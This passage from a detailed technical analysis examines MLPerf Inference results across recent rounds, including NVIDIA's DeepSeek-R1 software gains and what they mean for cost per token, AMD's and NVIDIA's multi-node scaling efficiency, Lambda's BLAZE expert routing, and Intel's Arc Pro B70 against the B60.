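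NVIDIA does not publish how much each change contributed, and it names no specific cause for the Llama 3.1 405B gains. Red Hat measured individual changes, but on a different test, the speech-recognition model Whisper. Tuning the batch size, a simple setting, gave the largest gain there, raising throughput by 40%. Letting the CPU schedule work without making the GPU wait added 12.8%, and CUDA Graphs added 6%.

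### Techniques for the interactive scenario

NVIDIA lists four other techniques for DeepSeek-R1's new interactive scenario, where each user must get at least 66.7 tokens a second.

If the same GPUs handle both prefill and decode, a long new prompt can interrupt answers already being generated. NVIDIA's serving framework, Dynamo, can assign the two phases to different GPUs. The operator can then divide the model differently for each phase and choose how many GPUs each one gets. However, the KV cache has to move from the prefill GPUs to the decode GPUs. Inside an NVL72 rack, each GPU's links carry 1,800 GB a second, so moving a 4 GB cache would take a few milliseconds.

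In v5.1, NVIDIA reported that this split contributed to a per-GPU gain of nearly 1.5 times in the interactive scenario of Llama 3.1 405B. However, NVIDIA compared a GB200 rack that used the split with an eight-GPU B200 server that did not, so the gain also includes the benefit of the rack's faster connections.

NVIDIA's Wide Expert Parallel spreads a model's experts over many GPUs, so each GPU reads fewer parameters from memory. This helps with small batches, which leave GPUs waiting for parameters to arrive. DeepSeek-R1 fills about 336 GB at four bits per parameter. If a step uses every expert at least once, each of eight GPUs must read roughly 42 GB. At 8 terabytes a second this takes 5.3 milliseconds, more than a third of the 15 milliseconds allowed for each token. With the experts spread over 72 GPUs, each GPU reads only 4.7 GB, which takes 0.6 milliseconds. The technique requires fast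 links because tokens travel among many more GPUs.

**Multi-token prediction.** This is the form of speculative decoding that MLCommons allows in the test, with up to three guessed tokens in each pass.

Dynamo's cache-aware router estimates how much work a new request would create for each group of GPUs and sends the request to a suitable one. A group that already holds the cache for the same opening text can skip part of the prefill, while a group whose memory is nearly full is a poor choice. The benchmark's questions probably share little opening text, so the benefit in MLPerf should come mainly from spreading the load. A chatbot that puts the same long instructions before every conversation could gain much more. Red Hat's scheduler for GPT-OSS 120B also weighed cache use and queue length.

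The April scores fit this account. NVIDIA's results table implies 3,481 tokens a second per GPU for a GB300 rack in the interactive scenario, but only 617 for the best server with eight B300s. In the server scenario, Nebius' rack was just 6% ahead per GPU. Some of the interactive gap may come from tuning, since few companies entered. The older GB200 rack came within 4% of the GB300 rack in the interactive scenario. The GB300's main advantages are faster arithmetic and more memory, which matter less when fetching parameters takes most of the time.

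Multi-token prediction can't explain the 2.77-fold gain, because MLCommons allowed it only in the interactive scenario, which had no DeepSeek-R1 scores in v5.1. Other accounts still combine the two lists of techniques. NVIDIA's Dave Salvator told taekim that the speed-ups came from computing kernels, communication kernels and multi-token prediction, and NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* attributes the gains to all six techniques.

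The role of separating prefill from decode is less clear. NVIDIA credits it only for the interactive scenario in v6.0, but its benchmark page also links Dynamo to the DeepSeek-R1 results in v5.1. The submitted settings would show whether Nebius used it.

### What the gain does to the cost of a token

NVIDIA says the speed-up reduces the cost of producing each token by more than 60%. If a rack costs the same per hour and produces $g$ times as many tokens, the saving per token is

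$$1 - \frac{1}{g}$$

For a gain of 2.77 times, this comes to 64%. The other three gains in NVIDIA's table give savings of 40%, 34% and 17%.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rack costs $300 an hour to own and run. At the September server rate, it produces about 750 million tokens an hour, which works out to 40 cents per million. At Nebius' April rate, it produces 2.07 billion tokens an hour, or 14 cents per million.

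This calculation assumes the rack's hourly cost stays the same. NVIDIA describes the power footprint as unchanged, but GPUs that spend less time idle may draw more electricity. If electricity made up a fifth of the hourly cost and consumption rose by 10%, the saving would fall only from 64% to 63%.

Demand matters much more, because an operator whose only rack is half used still pays for the whole rack after the update and sells no more tokens than before. Operators get the full saving if they can fill the extra capacity, or if they have enough racks to switch some off or avoid buying more.

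The calculation also assumes that the operator had been running software no better than NVIDIA's September entry, and that users accept the server scenario's speeds. At the interactive limit, the GB300 rack produces less than half as many tokens per GPU as Nebius' rack did in the server scenario, so each token costs about 2.3 times as much.

### How much came from an untuned first attempt

The GB300 and the DeepSeek-R1 test both made their first appearance in the September 2025 round. NVIDIA's engineers had to prepare new hardware and a new kind of model for the same deadline, so their first scores probably left a lot of room for improvement. Comparing the gain on this test with gains on others gives some idea of how much room there was. The v6.1 figures below come from NVIDIA's September 2026 table, and some rows compare different submitters' machines.

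| Test and hardware | Rounds | Server gain | Offline gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GB300 rack | v5.1 to v6.0 | 2.75 times | 1.60 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB200 rack | v5.1 to v6.0 | 2.01 times | 1.68 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 rack | v5.1 to v6.0 | 1.52 times | 1.21 times |
| Qwen3-VL, eight B300s | v6.0 to v6.1 | 2.58 times | 1.69 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, four GB300 racks | v6.0 to v6.1 | 1.30 times | 1.08 times |
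| GPT-OSS 120B, eight B200s | v6.0 to v6.1 | 1.03 times | 0.98 times |
| Llama 2 70B, eight B200s | v6.0 to v6.1 | 0.99 times | 0.98 times |

Most of the large gains come in a test's second round. Qwen3-VL was new in April, and by September its best scores on eight B300s had risen by almost the same factors as DeepSeek-R1's had in the six months after its first round. Submitters have tuned Llama 2 70B for years, and its best scores on eight B200s fell slightly, presumably because the April leader did not enter that system again or ran it a little differently.

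GPT-OSS 120B was also new in April but hardly improved on eight B200s. Submitters could run a separate copy on each GPU, so they had less to get wrong than with a model split across several GPUs.

Differences between submitters in the same round also suggest that software affects performance. In April, NVIDIA's four-rack GB300 system produced 5,400 tokens a second per GPU in the server scenario, while Nebius' single rack produced 7,994, or 48% more. Offline, the difference was only 8%. Spreading the work over four racks may explain part of the server gap, but not why Nebius' server with eight B200s beat NVIDIA's GB200 rack by 38% per GPU. Both use Blackwell chips and NVIDIA's rack has the better connections, so NVIDIA evidently had not found the best server settings for its own hardware.

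The 2.77-fold gain is still real for anyone who was running software like NVIDIA's September entry, but it is a poor basis for predicting the next six months. By v6.1, the four-rack system had improved to 7,042 tokens a second per GPU in the server scenario, still 12% below Nebius's April result.

### Red Hat's older chips and NVIDIA's Qwen3-VL record

Better software can outweigh a newer chip. In April, Red Hat ran Qwen3-VL on eight B200s and classified 79.04 products a second offline and 67.86 in the server scenario. The best system with eight B300s classified 78 offline but 45 in the server scenario, so the older B200s were 50% faster there.

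Red Hat used vLLM and credits its gains to several changes. It sped up the vision encoder by 30–40%, used faster kernels for the experts, and ran attention over images in 8-bit numbers. It also processed the shortest jobs first. Suppose three requests arrive together, and one needs 4 seconds while the other two need 0.2 seconds each (invented figures). They finish after 4, 4.2 and 4.4 seconds if the long one goes first, and after 0.2, 0.4 and 4.4 seconds if it goes last, which cuts the average delay from 4.2 to 1.7 seconds. Long requests can wait too long if short ones keep arriving, but the test allows 1% of requests to miss the 12-second limit.

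The result reflects Nebius's B300 entry more than the B300 itself. Nebius's eight B300s classified 45 products a second in the server scenario, only two more than its four GB300s, which use the same generation of GPU. Eight B300s should have done much better. By September, another submitter's B300 server had reached 116 products a second, compared with 69 for the best eight B200s.

The Qwen3-VL record that NVIDIA cites is almost certainly Red Hat's entry. NVIDIA's results table lists 79 in the offline scenario and 68 in the server scenario for a Dell machine with eight B200s, running "RHEL 10.1" (Red Hat Enterprise Linux) and "vLLM CentML". Red Hat says it used vLLM with CentML's optimisations. The entry number is probably 6.0-0094. Lambda's footnotes identify Red Hat's GPT-OSS entry as 6.0-0091, and 6.0-0094 is the only number close to it among the seven that NVIDIA cites for its records.

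NVIDIA's article on the round does not mention Red Hat in connection with this record. It says the Qwen3-VL submission used vLLM and mentions the benefits on "the latest GPUs like NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra", although the record was set on ordinary Blackwell chips. NVIDIA can still fairly count the record as a result for its platform. A second article from Red Hat attributes its scores to "deep engineering co-design with NVIDIA" and says the Qwen3-VL system also used Dynamo.

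### Lambda's three percentages

Lambda reports gains of 29% from newer chips, 9% from a software update and 31% from a change in how a model selects its experts. The effects of the newer chips and the software update are less cleanly separated than Lambda suggests.

The 29% difference is between four GB300s and four B200s on GPT-OSS 120B. Nobody submitted a system with four B200s, so Lambda halved the best offline score for eight, which was Red Hat's 93,071 tokens a second. Halving is reasonable for a model that fits on one GPU. But Lambda calls the difference "pure hardware" and says both systems used NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software, when Red Hat used vLLM. NAND Research repeats the claim that the software was identical.

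If the baseline were half of Nebius' TensorRT-LLM score instead, the gain would be 40%. Nebius' results give a cleaner comparison because the same company tuned both chips with the same family of software. Its single GB300 produced 15,372 tokens a second offline, 43% more than each of its eight B200s, and 14,973 in the server scenario, 37% more. Lambda's 29% therefore probably understates the benefit of the newer chip.

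The 9% comes from Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s. Lambda used newer versions of TensorRT-LLM and CUDA, NVIDIA's basic software for programming its GPUs, and reached 160,403 tokens a second offline. The baseline is Lenovo's v5.1 entry on the same type of hardware, so the gain includes the effect of any other differences in the two companies' setups. In the server test, where users are waiting, Lambda's score per GPU is only about 1% above the best that NVIDIA listed in v5.1.

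BLAZE, developed with the Stevens Institute of Technology, is the technique behind the 31%. In a mixture-of-experts model, many tokens may choose the same few experts. The GPUs that hold those experts then become overloaded and the others wait for them. BLAZE adds a small, constantly adjusted bias to the router's scores, which steers a token to a less busy expert when the choice was close. Lambda puts the overhead at 0.1% per decode step and says the system still met MLPerf's accuracy requirements without retraining. It tested the technique on GPT-OSS 120B with eight B200s:

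| Measure | Without BLAZE | With BLAZE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 99th percentile | 2,903 ms | 2,001 ms | −31% |
| Time per output token, 99th percentile | 9.58 ms | 10.28 ms | +7% |
| Throughput | 15,560 tokens/s | 16,167 tokens/s | +4% |

Time to first token improved the most, probably because prefill sends thousands of tokens to the experts at once. Later tokens took slightly longer but stayed well under the 80-millisecond limit.

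The test conditions make the result hard to generalise. Lambda split each copy of the model across four GPUs, which creates the imbalance that BLAZE corrects. Lambda's closed-division GB300 entry did not split the model. The system with BLAZE produced less than a fifth of the 87,444 tokens a second that Nebius got from eight B200s in the server scenario. An operator who only wanted to run GPT-OSS 120B would do better to keep each copy on one GPU. BLAZE could be more useful for models such as DeepSeek-R1 that don't fit on one GPU, but Lambda's entry does not test that. The BLAZE entry is in the open division, and MLCommons did not verify its comparison with the run without BLAZE.

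### NVIDIA's v6.1 gains and Vera Rubin

In September 2026, NVIDIA said that new software had raised performance by a factor of up to 1.6 since v6.0, but it didn't name the test. The closest match in its tables is Qwen3-VL in the server scenario, where the best GB300 result per GPU rose by a factor of 1.56. The April result came from only four GPUs and the September one from a full rack, so this again compares a first attempt at a new test with a second. NVIDIA also mentions further improvements after the deadline, which MLPerf had not reviewed.

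The same round brought the first results for Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack, also with 72 GPUs. On DeepSeek-R1 it produced 1,183,327 tokens a second offline, 1,175,890 in the server scenario and 652,750 in the interactive one. The following ratios compare its throughput per GPU with the GB300 results in NVIDIA's v6.1 table:

| Test | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
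| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.75 times | 2.32 times | 2.51 times |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.83 times | 1.92 times | 3.74 times |

NVIDIA advertises a gain of "up to 3.7x", which must refer to Qwen3-VL in the interactive scenario. That scenario was new in v6.1, so the GB300 result was a first attempt too and may improve considerably. HardverFokusz.hu gives Vera Rubin's lead over the GB300 as 95%, which is closer to most of the other ratios. In the server scenario for DeepSeek-R1, Vera Rubin's lead shrinks from 2.32 to 2.04 times if the baseline is Nebius' rack from April.

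Vera Rubin kept 99% of its offline throughput in the server scenario of DeepSeek-R1, while the GB300 kept only 50% in its first round. The new rack may have benefited from a year of software work on the same test. It has much less to gain from better handling of the latency limits, so repeating the GB300's 2.75-fold improvement would require offline throughput to rise almost as much.

NVIDIA entered Vera Rubin as a preview system, so it must resubmit the rack once the system is available and match these scores. The company expects to exceed them. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) predicts that performance will keep rising as NVIDIA optimises its software. Koparkar also reports that, in its first MLPerf Endpoints result, the rack delivered more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt for AI agents. Because that figure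 is per watt, it can't be compared with the ratios above.

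## Scaling across many servers

MLPerf scores whole systems, so a submitter can also raise its total by adding servers. MLCommons counted 30% more multi-node systems in v6.0 than in v5.1. The share of systems with more than ten nodes rose from 2% to 10%, and the largest system, from NVIDIA, had 72 nodes and 288 GPUs. Node counts are a poor measure of size because nodes hold different numbers of GPUs. A single GB300 rack has 18 nodes and 72 GPUs, while AMD's 11-node cluster has 87 GPUs.

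### Copies and split models

The simplest way to use many machines is to put a complete copy of the model on each GPU or server. A program called a load balancer sends each request to one copy, which generates the whole answer. The copies exchange no data, so the network carries only prompts and answers. AMD's cluster generated about a million tokens a second on Llama 2 70B. At four bytes per token, that is 4 MB a second, or about 3% of what a gigabit office network can carry.

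A model that doesn't fit on one GPU needs far more network bandwidth, because the GPUs that share a copy exchange data in every layer for every token. A mixture-of-experts model close to DeepSeek-R1's shape might have 60 layers, eight experts per token in each layer, and vectors of 7,000 numbers. Sending the vector to eight experts at one byte per number and returning the results at two bytes would move 168 KB per layer, or about 10 MB per token. At 8,000 tokens a second, each GPU would have to send roughly 80 GB a second. Inside a GB300 rack, each GPU's links carry 900 GB a second in each direction, while a port on Quantum-X800 InfiniBand, the network NVIDIA used between racks, carries 100 GB a second.

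Network delay also matters. With sixty layers, each token requires 120 exchanges. If a slower network added a hypothetical 10 microseconds to each exchange, every token would take 1.2 milliseconds longer, which is 8% of the time DeepSeek-R1's interactive limit allows per token.

Broken hardware also takes away less capacity when each copy runs on its own GPU. Suppose one GPU in 100 is broken, again an invented rate. With one copy per GPU, the operator loses 1% of its capacity. If a copy needs eight GPUs, a given group of eight has a 92% chance of being fully working, and a group of 72 has only a 48% chance, so the operator needs spares.

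| Entry in v6.0 | GPUs | Nodes | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, Llama 2 70B | 87 | 11 | one copy per GPU |
| AMD, GPT-OSS 120B | 94 | 12 | probably one copy per GPU |
| Nebius, GPT-OSS 120B | 72 | 18 | probably one copy per GPU |
| Nebius, DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 18 | copies split over GPUs inside the rack |
| NVIDIA, DeepSeek-R1 | 288 | 72 | copies split inside racks, probably not between them |

The guide by Arunachalam and colleagues describes AMD's layout, in which the operator downloads the complete model onto every node and starts a worker program on each. One head node distributes the requests. The number 87 also suggests that each copy of the model runs on a single GPU, because 87 doesn't divide evenly into groups of two, four or eight.

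NVIDIA does not explain how it divided DeepSeek-R1 over its four racks. One rack has enough memory for more than 50 copies of the model, so NVIDIA did not need to split a copy between racks. InfiniBand probably carried little more than requests and answers.

### AMD's million tokens a second

AMD entered both a single server and a cluster in the same round, with the same model files, so its results give a fairly clean measure of what is lost in scaling. Scaling efficiency is the throughput of the whole cluster divided by what it would produce if every unit worked as fast as it does alone:

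$$E = \frac{T_N}{N \cdot T_1}$$

Here $T_N$ is the cluster's throughput, $N$ the number of units and $T_1$ the throughput of one unit. The unit can be a GPU or a node, and the choice changes the answer. In the server scenario of Llama 2 70B, one eight-GPU server produced 100,282 tokens a second, or 12,535 per GPU, and the cluster produced 1,016,380:

$$E_{\text{GPU}} = \frac{1{,}016{,}380}{87 \times 12{,}535} = 93\%, \qquad E_{\text{node}} = \frac{1{,}016{,}380}{11 \times 100{,}282} = 92\%$$

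Eleven full nodes would have 88 GPUs, but AMD left out GPUs that were unhealthy, and this system was one short. The missing GPU lowers the scaling figure if it is calculated by node, but not if it is calculated by GPU. AMD's announcement, in Digital Terminal, gives 93%, and Principled Technologies gives 92%. The count by GPU is the better measure of software and network overhead, though someone who has paid for 11 servers may care more about the count by node.

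| Test and scenario | Cluster, tokens/s | Efficiency by GPU | Efficiency by node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | 1,042,110 | 93% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 1,016,380 | 93% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 785,522 | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, offline | 1,031,070 | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 900,054 | 93% | 91% |

The gap is wider for GPT-OSS because two of the 96 GPUs were missing. AMD describes that result as close to "ideal 12x scaling", but it bases its percentages on the number of GPUs, not the 12 nodes.

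Copies that exchange no data should scale almost perfectly, so the 7% loss needs explaining. In the log of the offline Llama run, the earliest answers arrive after 1,330 seconds and the last after 1,388, which suggests that each worker returned all its answers in one batch when it finished. On average, answers arrived 28 seconds before the end, so the GPUs may have spent about 2% of the run waiting for the slowest to finish. The average wait on a single server was almost the same, 27 seconds, but that run lasted 67 minutes instead of 23, so the wait was only 0.7% of the run. The shorter run may therefore account for a little over one percentage point of the loss. The single head node, which sends every request and collects every answer, could account for some of the rest.

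In the server scenario, the efficiency partly reflects the load AMD chose. Its guide recommends a load of 90% of the single servers' combined rate, and the logged run used 92%. At that load, the cluster stayed well within the limits. Its 99th-percentile time per output token was 106 milliseconds, compared with 161 on the single server and a limit of 200. AMD might have been able to raise the load, but not by much, because the server score was already 97.5% of the offline score.

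AMD says the server and interactive scenarios are harder to scale because delays must stay within the limits as the cluster grows. Yet interactive has the highest efficiency in the table. One possible reason is that random traffic varies less, relative to its average, as it grows. With Poisson arrivals, the typical variation from one second to the next is the square root of the average. AMD's single server handled 260 interactive requests a second, so the variation is 16 requests, or 6%. The cluster handled about 2,780, so the variation is 53, or 2%. If the load balancer sends each request to a GPU with room for it, a large cluster can keep a smaller share of its capacity idle for bursts.

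AMD's clusters have improved since September 2025. Wccftech lists open-division scores from v5.1 of 93,045 tokens a second for eight MI355Xs, 350,820 for 32 and 648,248 for 64, all on Llama 2 70B offline. Efficiency was therefore 94% at four nodes and 87% at eight. The rise from 648,248 to 1,042,110 breaks down as

$$1.61 \approx \underbrace{1.36}_{\text{more GPUs}} \times \underbrace{1.11}_{\text{faster single server}} \times \underbrace{1.06}_{\text{smaller scaling loss}}$$

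AMD reached a million mostly by using more GPUs. At April's rate per GPU, 64 GPUs would have reached about 767,000.

AMD calls the result a stepping stone towards Helios, its planned rack-scale system. That seems generous, since such a rack is mainly for letting many GPUs share one large model, and neither Llama 2 70B nor GPT-OSS needs that. AMD also credits "optimized GPU-to-GPU communication for multinode scaling", although separate copies of a model need hardly any communication between servers. The results are good evidence that AMD's software can keep 87 GPUs busy, but show little about how well MI355Xs in different servers would run a single copy of DeepSeek-R1.

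### NVIDIA's 288 GPUs

NVIDIA connected four GB300 racks with InfiniBand and ran DeepSeek-R1 at 2,494,310 tokens a second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario. The company describes the 288-GPU system as the largest ever submitted to any MLPerf Inference benchmark. That is 8,661 tokens a second per GPU offline and 5,400 in the server scenario. NVIDIA's best per-GPU figures for the GB300 NVL72 are 9,821 and 8,064, so the larger system reached 88% and 67% of those rates.

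If these were scaling efficiencies, a third of the hardware would have gone to waste in the server scenario. But they compare different submitters' work, and the baselines don't come from full racks. The 8,064 is Nebius' eight-GPU score, and the 9,821 almost certainly comes from a small system too. A full rack at that rate would have produced about 707,000 tokens a second, yet Nebius ranked first at that size with 673,936. Nebius' own entries are a better baseline:

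| GB300 system, DeepSeek-R1 | GPUs | Offline, per GPU | Server, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, part of a rack | 8 | 9,543 | 8,064 |
| Nebius, full rack | 72 | 9,360 | 7,994 |
| NVIDIA, four racks | 288 | 8,661 | 5,400 |

Nebius's performance per GPU fell only 2% offline and 1% in the server scenario when it went from eight to 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's system reached 93% of its full rack's performance per GPU offline and 68% in the server scenario.

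The large gap between 93% and 68% points to tuning. If the racks ran separate copies, adding racks should affect the two scenarios about equally, as it did in AMD's Llama cluster. By v6.1, NVIDIA's four-rack system had reached 88% of Nebius' April rate in the server scenario, so scaling probably explains at most about a third of the original shortfall. To measure the effect of scaling properly, one company would have to submit results for both one rack and four racks, with the same software and equally careful tuning.

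### GPT-OSS chip for chip

NVIDIA's platform also passed a million tokens a second on GPT-OSS, with 1,046,150 offline and 1,096,770 in the server scenario. NVIDIA's list of records gives these totals without the number of GPUs, but they match Nebius' entry with 72 GB300s. AMD's cluster had 22 more GPUs:

| GPT-OSS 120B | GPUs | Offline, per GPU | Server, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, GB300 | 72 | 14,530 | 15,233 |
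| AMD, MI355X | 94 | 10,969 | 9,575 |

Each GB300 had 32% higher throughput than each MI355X offline and 59% higher in the server scenario. The offline totals differ by only 1.5%, so a reader who saw only the two million-token headlines could easily think the chips perform equally. NVIDIA notes under its per-GPU figures that throughput per chip is not a primary MLPerf metric, but it is hard to compare systems of different sizes without it.

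Nebius also ran GPT-OSS on a single GB300. Compared with that run, the rack's scaling efficiency is 95% in the offline scenario and 102% in the server scenario. Since 72 chips cannot do more than 72 times the work of one equally well-used chip, the 102% figure must come from the settings or from smoother traffic. It also suggests how much such percentages can vary even when one company tunes both systems.

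### Three kinds of GPU on two continents

Dell and MangoBoost combined three generations of AMD GPUs in one system to run Llama 2 70B. The MI355Xs were in Dell's lab in the United States, and the older MI300Xs and MI325Xs were in Korea. The system produced 151,843 tokens a second offline and 141,521 in the server scenario. The Decoder calls the entry the first mixed MLPerf submission of any kind, while AMD claims only that it is the first to use three types of AMD GPU.

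Llama 2 70B fits on each of these GPUs, so no copy of the model had to be split across the Pacific. The difficulty is dividing the requests among GPUs of different speeds. In the server scenario, Dell's MI355X server alone scored 96,734 tokens a second, and MangoBoost's MI325X server scored 31,889. If the mixed system had one server of each type and sent each a third of the requests, the slowest server would limit the total. Even if the MI300X server were as fast as the MI325X server, the total would be only about 95,700 tokens a second, less than Dell's server alone. The software must therefore have given the faster GPUs a larger share.

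The arrangement's efficiency is harder to judge because AMD's announcement doesn't give the number of GPUs of each type. The separate scores of the two newer servers add up to 128,623, which leaves 12,898 of the combined score for the MI300Xs. Eight MI300Xs normally score more than 20,000, so either the system had fewer than eight or it lost some throughput to coordination.

The distance has a limited effect in the server scenario, which allows two seconds for the first token. Light in an optical fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km, so sending a request to the other continent and returning the first token adds at least 100 milliseconds. Later tokens arrive with roughly the same extra delay, so the time between them hardly changes. The interactive scenario allows only 450 milliseconds for the first token, and AMD's announcement gives no interactive score for this system.

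The result is encouraging for a company that already owns MI300Xs or MI325Xs, because it could keep using them after buying newer GPUs. The older GPUs added 46% to the output of Dell's MI355X server, and a company could run both generations at a single site. The entry does not show that distant sites can share a model too large for either of them. That would require a constant exchange of data, which running separate copies of the model avoids.

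### The 512-GPU cluster in v6.1

In September 2026, a cluster of 512 MI355Xs took first place on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server scenarios, according to HardverFokusz.hu, which reports the ranking without the scores. In the same round, NVIDIA's four GB300 racks produced about 2.7 million tokens a second offline and 2.03 million in the server scenario. If the ranking goes by total throughput, the AMD cluster must have exceeded both figures, which requires at least 5,260 tokens a second per GPU offline and 3,960 in the server scenario.

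Those rates are 56% of what NVIDIA got from each GB300, but the AMD cluster had 78% more GPUs, so it could finish first even if each GPU was only slightly more than half as fast. The ranking still shows that AMD's hardware could now run DeepSeek-R1 at a very large scale, five months after a round in which it had no result on that model. If the cluster used eight-GPU servers, it had 64 nodes, eight fewer than NVIDIA's much smaller system in April.

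An AMD partner probably submitted the cluster of 72 MI355X GPUs. *Posts by Neha Mathews*, an index of AMD engineering articles, mentions "record-setting results from our partners" and names GPT-OSS as the only test with a multi-node result, which used those 72 GPUs. A GB300 rack also has 72 GPUs, so readers can compare the totals directly. HardverFokusz.hu reports that NVIDIA's GB300 led GPT-OSS at that size.

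## Intel's workstation cards and stand-alone processors

Intel entered workstations with four to eight GPUs and one server with no GPU, while AMD and NVIDIA entered systems that filled racks. The Decoder sees the three chipmakers as pursuing different goals, and the gap in scores supports that view. On Llama 2 70B in the server scenario, four of Intel's Arc Pro B70 cards produced 1,698 tokens a second, according to Digital Today, while eight NVIDIA B300s produced 107,317. That makes one B300 about 32 times as fast as one B70, although its memory is only 13 times as fast. Faster arithmetic and much larger batches probably account for the rest of the difference.

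*Maxsun Intel Arc Pro B70 32G Graphics Card Hands On Impressions* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the B70's starting price as $949. Intel aims the cards at graphics professionals and developers who want to run models without sending private data to an outside service or paying for subscriptions. Several people in an office can share a machine with these cards. On GPT-OSS 120B, four B70s produced 952 tokens a second in the server scenario. Each user must get at least 12.5 tokens a second, so the system was generating at most about 76 answers at a time.

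### The cards and their scores

Intel's B-series cards differ in memory and in peak arithmetic speed. These figures come from a reference guide that Intel updated in March 2026:

| Card | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc Pro B70 | 32 GB | 608 GB/s | 367 trillion |
| Arc Pro B65 | 32 GB | 608 GB/s | 197 trillion |
| Arc Pro B60 | 24 GB | 456 GB/s | 197 trillion |
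| Arc Pro B50 | 16 GB | 224 GB/s | 170 trillion |

Intel submitted GPU results on four tests. Mujtaba's *Intel Arc Pro B70 Delivers A 80% Boost in MLPerf Inference v6.0* lists the scores for three of them. Each cell below shows the offline score, then the server score.

| System | GPT-OSS 120B, tokens/s | Llama 2 70B, tokens/s | Llama 3.1 8B, summaries/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B70s, 128 GB | 1,537 / 952 | 2,459 / 1,699 | 36.1 / 32.6 |
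| 4 B60s, 96 GB | 841 / 452 | 1,698 / 1,106 | 26.2 / 24.6 |
| 8 B60s, 192 GB | 1,602 / 884 | 3,271 / 2,200 | 52.8 / 49.2 |
| 4 B50s, 64 GB | | | 13.5 / 9.3 |
| 2 Xeon 6 processors, no GPU | | | 9.6 / 3.7 |

Mujtaba labels the last column as tokens per second, which can't be right, because four B70s would then be about 70 times slower on a model with eight billion parameters than on one with 70 billion. The figures make sense as news summaries per second, each probably 128 tokens long.

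Puget Systems' *Intel Arc Pro B70 Multi-GPU AI Inference Performance* tested four B70s outside MLPerf. It needed a correction in September 2026 because the benchmarking tool had used the wrong tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) to count one model's output.

### "Up to 1.8 times" the B60

Intel's headline claim is that the B70 is up to 1.8 times as fast as the B60. In a separate performance note, Intel gives an average gain of 1.51 (a geometric mean) and a range of 1.4 to 1.8, with the highest value on GPT-OSS 120B. Dividing the scores for four B70s by those for four B60s gives:

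| Test | Offline gain | Server gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.83 times | 2.10 times |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.45 times | 1.54 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.38 times | 1.33 times |

The range of gains Intel reports matches the offline column, and so does its average if the gain on the fourth test was about 1.42. Intel therefore seems to have left out the server scenario, where its new card had its largest gains, so "up to 1.8 times" slightly understates the chip's improvement.

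The claim is less modest when counted by card, because Intel's footnote describes the four B60s as two dual-GPU cards, so four new cards are being compared with two old ones. The B70 has one GPU per card and needs a full-width slot, according to StorageReview's *Intel Arc Pro B70 Review*. Four slots could instead hold four dual B60 cards, which is the eight-GPU row in the table of scores. Compared with that machine, four B70s are 8% faster on GPT-OSS in the server scenario and 4% faster offline, but 23–34% slower on the two Llama models. The B70s use half as many GPUs, which matters for power.

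### The memory left for users

Intel attributes the 1.8-fold gain on GPT-OSS to the B70's larger memory, which allows larger batches. The card has a third more memory than the B60, but the model takes up the same space on both systems, so the memory left over increases by much more than a third.

The 117 billion parameters of GPT-OSS take up 62 GB at MXFP4's 4.25 bits each. Some parts of the model stay at 16 bits, so the real total is closer to 65 GB. That is more than two B70s can hold in memory, and in Intel's system all four cards share one copy.

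| | 4 B70s | 4 B60s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 128 GB | 96 GB | 1.33 |
| Model parameters | 65 GB | 65 GB | |
| Left for the KV cache and working space | 63 GB | 31 GB | 2.0 |
| Left if working space takes 3 GB a card (assumed) | 51 GB | 19 GB | 2.7 |

The B70 system can therefore hold caches for at least twice as many users. If GPT-OSS chose four of its 128 experts for each token and used them all equally often, doubling the batch from 75 requests to 150 would raise the share of experts needed at each step from about 91% to 99%. The system would fetch only 9% more expert parameters to produce twice as many tokens.

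The same subtraction explains Intel's claim that several B70s hold up to 1.6 times as much KV cache as comparable rival cards. If the rivals have 24 GB each, as NVIDIA's RTX Pro 4000 does, a ratio of 1.6 with four cards implies that the model and working space take up about 43 GB. That is consistent with a 70-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter. With a much smaller model, the ratio would fall towards 1.33.

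Memory capacity is a plausible cause of the GPT-OSS result, but the scores don't separate it from other differences between the cards. The B70's peak arithmetic speed is 1.86 times the B60's, just above the offline gain of 1.83. Prefill depends on arithmetic speed, and the long articles in this test require a lot of prefill. The B70 also has a wider connection to the rest of the machine, because the two GPUs on a dual B60 card share one slot, and this helps when the cards exchange data for every token.

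The server gain of 2.10 exceeds every hardware ratio except the one for free memory. This seems to favour Intel's explanation, but the latency limit could produce the same result. If a step needs nearly all the experts, fetching 65 GB from four cards takes at least 36 milliseconds on B60s and 27 on B70s. The limit is 80 milliseconds per token, which leaves at most 44 milliseconds for everything else on B60s and 53 on B70s. The B70 has 1.2 times as much time left and does the remaining work 1.33 to 1.86 times as fast, so it could serve 1.6 to 2.2 times as many users even with no extra room for caches.

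A score for the B65 would help settle the matter, because the card has the same memory and bandwidth as the B70 but only the peak arithmetic speed of the B60. Intel's announcement mentions the B65 alongside the B70, but Mujtaba's tables contain no B65 scores.

### The software gain on the B60

Intel also reports that better software made the same B60 hardware up to 1.18 times as fast as in v5.1. The system in question has eight B60s, and the gain almost certainly comes from Llama 3.1 8B. For v5.1, Mujtaba, in *Intel Project Battlematrix With Arc Pro B60 GPUs Delivers 4x Better Perf/$*, gives scores of 6,472 offline and 5,348 in the server scenario, which must be tokens per second. At 128 tokens per summary, the v6.0 scores come to 6,762 and 6,294:

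$$\frac{6{,}762}{6{,}472} = 1.04, \qquad \frac{6{,}294}{5{,}348} = 1.18$$

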